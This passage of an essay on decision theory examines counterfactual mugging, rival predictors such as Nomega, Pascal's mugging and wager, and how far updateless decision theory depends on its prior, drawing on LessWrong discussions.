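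### The beggar and the god

In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a version that keeps that feature and makes the evidence much easier to gather. Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, had described it, and a reader recalled it in a comment on Nesov's post. Each day, a traveller on a road in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. She can give the beggar a penny or keep it. The god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given a beggar a penny that day.

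A selfish traveller does better with a policy of giving to beggars if the gods appear often enough, even though she seems to have no reason to give once a beggar is in front of her. If a gold coin is worth 1,000 pennies, she gains by giving as long as there are fewer than 1,000 beggars for each god. More people may take up begging when they hear that travellers are generous, just as people who pay Omega attract more impostors.

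Unlike Omega, the beggar does not have to tell the traveller anything. He may know nothing about the gods, and his honesty doesn't matter, only whether the gods exist and reward people as described. A beggar who invents the gods is an impostor of a sort, and beggars have an interest in spreading the story. But the traveller and her neighbours go out every day, and if the story is true, those who give, and only those, will sometimes come home with gold. Von Korff pointed out that if people got their food this way, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread quickly.

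One commenter on Nesov's post thought this version was a better guide to designing an agent, since an agent makes many decisions. After giving a penny, the traveller can still hope to gain from gods on later days, whereas someone who pays Nesov's Omega can expect nothing in return. This makes giving easier to accept, but partly because the choice has changed. If her gift today helps tomorrow's god predict that she will give, CDT may also recommend giving.

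### Larger promises

The threshold of 1 per cent is the $100 divided by the $10,000. If the visitor says that the prize would have been $1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and paying is worthwhile with up to 9,999 false requests for each genuine one. The commenter who calculated the 1 per cent threshold noticed that an impostor bold enough to promise $10,000 will not hesitate to promise much more, so a larger promise should not make anyone more willing to pay him.

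The same difficulty arises in Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares three ways your probability of being paid could change as the promised reward grows. If the probability falls more slowly than the reward grows, the mugger can always succeed by promising enough. If it falls at the same rate or faster, someone who refuses a small offer will also refuse a large one. The essay favors the same rate, because otherwise the mugger could change the decision by dividing one large deal into many small ones.

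In counterfactual mugging, the probability that a visitor is genuine should fall as the promised prize grows. A genuine Omega has to pay up on heads, while an impostor can name whatever prize works best without ever paying it, so very large prizes should be more common among impostors. This does not prove that the probability falls fast enough to offset the larger prize. But an agent whose trust stayed at 1 per cent whatever the promise would be easy to rob, and swindlers would learn to promise her more.

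Pascal's mugger promises a reward tomorrow, so his victim will find out then whether he keeps his word. He can tempt agents who follow CDT or EDT, since paying him might cause the reward. The counterfactual mugger can tempt only agents who care about what would have happened on heads, but he promises them no future reward, so they can't later catch him breaking his word.

### When insanity is the likelier explanation

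Some of Nesov's readers increased both the prize and what Omega asks for. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads. It landed tails, so Omega asks you to murder 15 people. Another reader had Omega ask you to blow up the observable universe.

A commenter, drawing on Yudkowsky's essay *Ethical Injunctions*, objected that raising the stakes in this way does not work, because you are more likely to have gone insane than to be facing such a choice. Like an impostor's demands, a delusion's demands do not depend on a prediction, and you would receive nothing if the coin landed heads. But testing the visitor may not reveal the delusion, since you can imagine the test results too.

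Higher stakes do not affect the threshold if the sacrifice and the prize grow in proportion. When the prize is worth 100 times the sacrifice, at least 1 per cent of such requests must be genuine to justify obedience, whether the sacrifice is $100 or something terrible. Higher stakes do affect how often the request is false. People who lose their sanity sometimes believe that a higher power has ordered them to kill, so a command to kill is better evidence of madness than a request for $100. If delusions of this kind were a million times as common as real Omegas with such demands, the prize would have to be worth more than a million times the sacrifice to justify obedience.

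One reader replied by imagining a world where Omega is a known part of the environment, people have long seen it keep promises of this type, and nobody considers it a sign of madness. This reader felt much less uncomfortable after imagining other people with similar dilemmas, and concluded that part of what had seemed a purely ethical constraint was social. Another reader called the appeal to insanity a dodge and asked what you would do if you were sane.

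These replies restore the thought experiment, but they do not help someone who actually hears such a command, because she has to judge her own sanity with faculties that may have failed. Others thought that if insanity is the more likely explanation for the request to kill, it is already the more likely explanation for meeting Omega. They may be right, but mistakenly giving away $100 does little harm, and a person can reasonably demand far better evidence before killing someone, because that cannot be undone.

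One participant would not have accepted a bet involving murder even before the toss. UDT does not require such a person to kill when the coin lands tails, however trustworthy Omega is, because killing never seemed the best policy to them.

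## Predictors who reward refusal

A policy of paying Omega in counterfactual mugging can cost you money even if no swindler learns of the policy. In 2009 a reader called Caspian, commenting on *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a second predictor, No-mega or Nomega, that is as trustworthy as Omega. Nomega explains the counterfactual mugging to you and, without asking you anything or offering you a choice, predicts whether you would have paid if Omega had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

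An impostor predicts nothing and takes $100 from anyone willing to hand it over. Nomega makes real predictions, tells the truth and never takes anyone's money, but it gives a prize only to people who would refuse to pay the real Omega. Someone disposed to pay Omega therefore misses the prize but loses nothing else. The tests that protect her from impostors don't help against Nomega, because if she would pay after seeing excellent proof, Nomega predicts that and gives her nothing. The contrarian in Newcomb's problem also rewards the opposite disposition, but it fills the box the player is choosing from, whereas Nomega may exist only in possible worlds where Omega never appears.

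### The one-third threshold

Caspian then imagined a magic box with a number p written on it. When you open the box, Nomega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin as usual. You may commit to a policy before you open the box.

If Omega comes out, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before, and refusing is worth nothing. If Nomega comes out, paying is worth nothing and refusing is worth $10,000. Paying is therefore the better policy when

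(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000,

and so when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33.

Another commenter got 9/29, or about 0.31, for the same problem. The answers differ because that commenter used a prize of 10 and a payment of 1, a ratio of 10 instead of 100. This ratio has little effect. Even if Omega asked for almost nothing, the threshold would rise only to one third, because Omega gives its prize only on heads, while Nomega gives its prize every time.

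The size of Nomega's prize matters far more:

| Nomega's prize | Chance of Nomega above which refusing is better |
|---|---|
| $100 | 98% |
| $1,000 | 83% |
| $10,000 | 33% |
| $100,000 | 4.7% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.5% |

Another of Nesov's readers imagined a predictor who gives $1 million to people who have made no commitment about counterfactual mugging and empties the bank accounts of people committed to paying. The prize alone would make refusing better if the chance of meeting this predictor exceeded about 0.5 per cent.

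Nomega also costs a payer much more than an impostor does, $10,000 rather than $100. A UDT agent can afford nearly 99 false requests for each genuine one, but not even one visit from Nomega for every two from Omega.

Agents who follow CDT or EDT would refuse Omega anyway, so they collect Nomega's prize without having to think about it. But if they can bind themselves before opening Caspian's box, they have to make the same calculation as a UDT agent.

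Caspian expected to meet neither predictor and so did not commit to paying or refusing. This isn't neutral, because someone who has made no commitment would still either pay or refuse if Omega came, and both predictors act on that.

Yudkowsky replied that the result depends on what Nomega predicts. He said he would get the $10,000 if it predicted what he would do knowing about Nomega, but not if it predicted what he would do without knowing. This is a fair point about people who have never thought of Nomega, since they cannot allow for it in their policy, but an agent who chooses a policy by considering every possible world has already thought of it.

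### Omega and Nomega at even odds

In 2020 a LessWrong contributor used Nomega to argue that UDT doesn't recommend paying at all. The contributor had found the arguments for paying persuasive but still felt that giving up $100 for no real gain could not count as winning. If UDT recommended refusal, nobody would have to choose between the theory and that feeling. The argument rests on this table:

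| Possibility | Prior probability | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, and the coin lands heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, and the coin lands tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected payoff | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

When Omega asks for money, the agent knows that she is not in Nomega's world. But she also knows that the coin did not land heads, and under UDT she should choose her policy as if she did not know this. The contributor argued that she should also choose as if she did not know she was outside Nomega's world, and so keep her $100.

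The arithmetic is correct, and one half is well above the threshold of 0.33. But the conclusion depends on the one half, and the contributor admitted that Omega seems more likely to exist than Nomega but could not say why. If Omega were three times as likely as Nomega, paying would be worth $3,712.50 and refusing $2,500.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Nesov objected that the argument proves too much, since it is just as easy to invent a being who gives $50,000 to people committed to paying Omega, or one who rewards people for betraying each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or for cooperating. He concluded that thought experiments have to leave such beings out, because allowing them means a theory like UDT can be made to recommend anything in any thought experiment. A commenter in 2010 had noticed the same problem after inventing a being who rewards people disposed to take both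 boxes in Newcomb's problem, and called the technique "too powerful".

An author who wants to compare theories can exclude Nomega, as authors exclude swindlers. But when an agent uses UDT in her own life, nobody has excluded anything from her prior. A critic could also turn the objection against UDT, by accepting everything Nesov says about Nomega and counting it as a reason to prefer CDT. A being who never appears can overturn the advice only for an agent whose choices take account of worlds she knows are not her own. A CDT agent who learns that nobody is paying people to refuse Omega can ignore the possibility.

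The contributor answered that counterfactual mugging is a special case. In other problems, people can ignore imaginary gods until one shows up. A commitment to pay Omega has to be made before any being has appeared, because by the time Omega appears the coin has already landed tails. The contributor therefore saw the commitment as a bet on which god exists, and thought people should decline such bets.

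Nesov replied, correctly, that refusing is also a policy with an expected payoff and gets no special credit for being the status quo. In the contributor's table, all $5,000 from refusing comes from Nomega, so refusing is as much a bet on Nomega as paying is a bet on Omega.

### Whether rival predictors cancel out

Nesov also thought it might be unnecessary to exclude the rivals. If nobody specifies what they reward, some will reward paying and others refusing, and these incentives will almost certainly cancel. Paying then keeps its advantage of $4,950 for each visit from Omega.

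The more of these beings there are, the more exactly their rewards have to cancel. Suppose an agent expects 1,000 visits from other beings for each visit from Omega, and each being gives $10,000 either to payers or to refusers. Refusing becomes the better policy if more than 50.025 per cent of these beings reward refusal. She therefore needs a reason to think that the two kinds of being are almost perfectly balanced.

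In an earlier online discussion, one participant tried to provide such a reason by pairing every being with a "dual" that treats payers the way the being treats refusers, and vice versa. If a being and its dual are equally likely, together they give no reason to pay or to refuse. Omega's dual tells the same story as Omega but is lying, because it rewards people who would refuse. Since Omega is honest by stipulation, the participant considered its dual far less probable and concluded that Omega still gives people a reason to pay.

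Another participant objected that if honesty affects the probabilities for Omega and its dual, it should also affect them for other pairs, which will no longer balance because some honest beings will have lying duals. The first participant then changed the definition so that a dual also reverses what it says about itself. But an honest dual of Omega would care whether people would pay the dual, not Omega, so it no longer gives the opposite incentive for the same act. The two did not settle the matter. The first participant was uneasy anyway, because if the symmetry failed anywhere, beings with tiny probabilities and enormous prizes might determine every choice.

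The pairing is a reasonable first guess for an agent who knows nothing about which beings exist. It is less convincing for what Caspian called "fallible human analogues" of the two predictors. Lenders like people who would repay a debt even if they could escape it. A family may entrust its savings only to someone who would never hand money to a stranger because of a story. Which kind of person does better depends on how people actually behave, which cannot be inferred from symmetry.

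### Omega has appeared and Nomega has not

Several readers thought that seeing Omega settles the matter. One wrote that once Omega appears, the chance that it exists is about 1, while the chance that Nomega exists is still almost zero. An ordinary agent who updates on evidence would agree, but she would also update on the coin's result and refuse to pay. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* describes this dilemma, and the usual solution is to set aside only the possibilities that the agent's choice doesn't affect.

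A participant in the 2020 discussion illustrated this with a red button and a green one. The agent's prior gives a 75 per cent chance that a sign will tell her to press red for $5, and a 25 per cent chance that it will tell her to press green. She sees the sign for green but doesn't update, so she still gives three times as much weight to worlds where the sign says red. She presses green anyway, because her response to the green sign makes no difference in those worlds.

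The participant thought that seeing Omega removes Nomega from consideration in the same way. The contributor correctly replied that it does not, because Nomega predicts what she would do if Omega asked her for $100 and pays her accordingly, whereas nobody in the red-sign worlds predicts what she would do if she saw the green sign. Her answer to Omega therefore affects Nomega's world just as it affects the world where the coin landed heads. After conceding this, the participant defended paying only on the ground that Nomega is less probable.

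A commenter on Nesov's post had argued instead that seeing Omega is more probable than seeing Omega while Nomega also watches. This is true, but Nomega doesn't have to be in the same world as Omega. In the contributor's table the two never exist together, and refusing still has the higher expected payoff.

In the 2010 discussion, Nesov considered what evidence could put a real agent in the position his thought experiment describes. Omega would have to convince the agent that Nomega was improbable all along. Proof that Nomega does not exist would not be enough, because an updateless agent also cares about possible worlds where it does. His opponent thought this demanded a lot of Omega. A long record of honest dealing might persuade the agent that Omega keeps its promises, but it would be no evidence of how much weight Nomega deserved beforehand.

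### Whether Nomega is less probable to begin with

One reason to give Nomega less weight is that it takes longer to describe. The Solomonoff prior, a theoretical way of assigning probabilities to every world a computer could generate, roughly halves a world's probability for each extra bit needed to specify it. The participant who had used the buttons example pointed out that a description of Nomega must include its interest in how people would treat Omega. If this takes 100 extra bits, Nomega is 2^100, or about 10^30, times less probable than Omega.

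The contributor objected that Nomega need not simulate a meeting with Omega, since one can often predict what a program will do without running it. The participant answered that the method is irrelevant because the description still has to pick out this one hypothetical meeting from everything else Nomega might have cared about.

The participant seems to be right, and the argument works with far fewer than 100 bits. If the prizes are equal, paying is better when Omega is at least 2.02 times as likely as Nomega, which takes just over one extra bit.

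But a short description can specify a huge prize. "Ten to the fortieth power dollars" takes only a few words, and an offer that large from a Nomega would outweigh a disadvantage of 100 bits if the agent valued money without limit. Some other being might offer the same sum to people who would pay Omega, which again raises the question of whether the rival offers cancel out.

A being can also reward refusal without any interest in Omega. Abram Demski imagines a world of lizards who value "updateful" behaviour for its own sake in *In defense of open minded UDT*. They greatly reward anyone whose policy is to act on what she has learned, as EDT and CDT recommend. Such an agent would refuse Omega, so the lizards have the same effect as Nomega, even though their tastes can be described without mentioning coins, requests for $100 or Omega.

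### How much UDT depends on its prior

Demski supposes that an agent's prior gives a 50 per cent chance each to living in Lizard World and living on Earth. The agent finds herself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. If the lizards' reward for refusing is larger than what Omega offers, UDT tells her to refuse, although she can see that she is on Earth and will never meet a lizard. Demski thinks this problem is widespread, because agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior will contain many strange beings with strange preferences.

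One commenter asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary agent might also refuse ever to eat an apple because she believes that a god who never intervenes will reward her for it after death. Demski answered that UDT has both that problem and the problem of the lizards, and that the methods ordinary agents can use against the first problem do not help UDT with the lizards. A UDT agent has to keep trying to please the lizards even after learning that it lives on Earth, when an ordinary agent could stop thinking about them.

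Another commenter pointed out that the lizards matter only if they outweigh anti-lizards who punish the same behaviour. Demski admitted overstating the case, but did not expect everything to cancel out. Demski thought that, with a broad prior not designed to avoid the problem, a UDT agent would often be influenced more by other possible worlds than by what it knew about its own.

A commenter who broadly agreed with the 2020 post similarly conceded that UDT might do almost anything in a given situation, depending on its prior, and that the prior matters much more for UDT than for CDT or EDT. The commenter still thought it most useful to ask what UDT recommends assuming nothing else in the prior interferes, provided that people remember they are assuming this.

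The same commenter suggested that interference becomes more likely as the problem becomes less probable. Suppose the prior probability of a visit from Omega is one in a million. A policy of paying is then worth about half a cent in expectation. If other possibilities in the prior reward refusers by more than that on average, UDT will recommend refusing instead.

Nesov replied that CDT and EDT depend on their priors too. A refrigerator might fall from the sky and wreck an experiment, but nobody includes this possibility when working out what those theories recommend. He compared Nomega to a funding agency that will pay for an experiment only if its results are politically acceptable, and thought it equally unreasonable to include the agency. This is a sensible rule for constructing thought experiments. But a UDT agent cannot dismiss Nomega by finding that it is absent from her own world, whereas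 a CDT agent can dismiss the refrigerator by looking up and seeing that none is falling.

The commenter who started the 2010 discussion said Nesov had admitted he didn't know what he would do if the counterfactual mugging really happened to him. The commenter explained that anyone who intends to pay Omegas will lose to Nomegas, anyone who intends to refuse will lose to Omegas, and nobody knows whether Omegas outnumber Nomegas in our universe. If the prizes are equal, Omegas would actually have to outnumber Nomegas by about two to one for paying to be the better policy. The commenter added that to choose the policy they would regret least, people would have to know their own priors more accurately than is humanly possible.

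One participant in the discussion of *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* held that an agent with a broad prior has a reason to pay because muggers like Omega are more likely to exist than "anti-muggers" like Nomega. Another doubted that anyone knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose for a given prior, and so doubted that the theory was useful. That doubt seems justified for a prior over all possible worlds, because nobody can write one down. But it isn't a reason to refuse, since an agent who can't tell which beings are more likely also can't tell that refusing is better.

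Demski proposes letting the agent's prior catch up slowly with her evidence, so that she might decide this year by what she believed last year. This would give her a principled reason to treat Omega's existence differently from the result of the coin toss. If people have known for decades that Omega visits them and Nomega does not, she has already stopped giving weight to Nomega. But she has not yet taken account of a coin that landed this morning, so she pays Omega.

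The proposal has a drawback, which Demski discusses through an imaginary critic. According to the agent's original prior, she would do better if she never updated, so she has an incentive to change herself into an agent who doesn't. Demski answers that the original prior may not deserve that much trust, since an agent who starts out knowing very little will give weight to a lot of nonsense.

### The comparison with Pascal's wager

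The contributor remarked in 2020 that counterfactual mugging was starting to look like Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains the argument, believers receive an infinite reward if God exists, and what they give up by believing is finite. So any probability of God's existence above zero, however small, gives believing an infinite expected value.

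The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. Other gods might offer infinite rewards for believing in them instead, and the same reasoning would support believing in each of them. Diderot observed in 1746 that an imam could argue this way just as well.

The closest relative of Nomega is the Perverse Master in Michael Martin's *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God* (1983). He inflicts infinite torment on anyone who believes in God or any other supernatural being, including himself, and gives infinite bliss to people who believe in none. Like Nomega, he rewards people for turning down someone else's offer.

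Martin argues that for every such being we can conceive of another whose rewards and punishments cancel the first one's. Only the ordinary advantages and disadvantages of belief then remain, and he thinks they favour unbelief. The same reasoning in counterfactual mugging would leave only the loss of $100, and so favour refusing. Nesov also expects the rivals to cancel, but concludes that the agent should pay. The disagreement is over whether Omega is one of the beings that cancel. Nesov said the real problem was to keep Omega in the calculation instead of discarding it as one more Nomega. Omega stays in the thought experiment because it is the only being described, but an agent choosing a policy before any being has appeared has no such description to rely on.

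The comparison fails in one respect because Omega's prize is finite. A Perverse Master threatens infinite expected torment whether his chance of existing is one in a million or one in two, but if Nomega has one chance in a million of existing, a payer loses only one cent in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that rival gods must offer infinite rewards to cause Pascal trouble. Nomega can cause trouble with an ordinary sum of money, but only if Nomega's existence is probable enough.

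Differences in probability therefore help Omega more than they help Pascal's God. Pascal's defenders have argued that his God is simpler than the alternatives, or backed by tradition, and so more probable. But if every god offers an infinite expected reward, a higher probability doesn't make one bet worth more than another. The philosopher George Schlesinger had to add a principle that breaks such ties in favour of the more probable god. Omega and Nomega need no extra principle, because $10,000 at a probability of 0.4 is worth more than $10,000 at 0.1. Finite prizes can also cancel exactly, whereas infinity minus infinity is undefined, so Martin's infinite rewards and punishments do not strictly cancel.

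Proof would also affect the two cases differently. An ordinary believer could stop worrying about a Perverse Master if God appeared and proved that none existed, but a UDT agent would still have to consider the worlds with a Nomega even if Omega proved that there wasn't one. Until they get such proof, ordinary believers have to worry about the Perverse Master, while people who would refuse Omega anyway never have to worry about Nomega.
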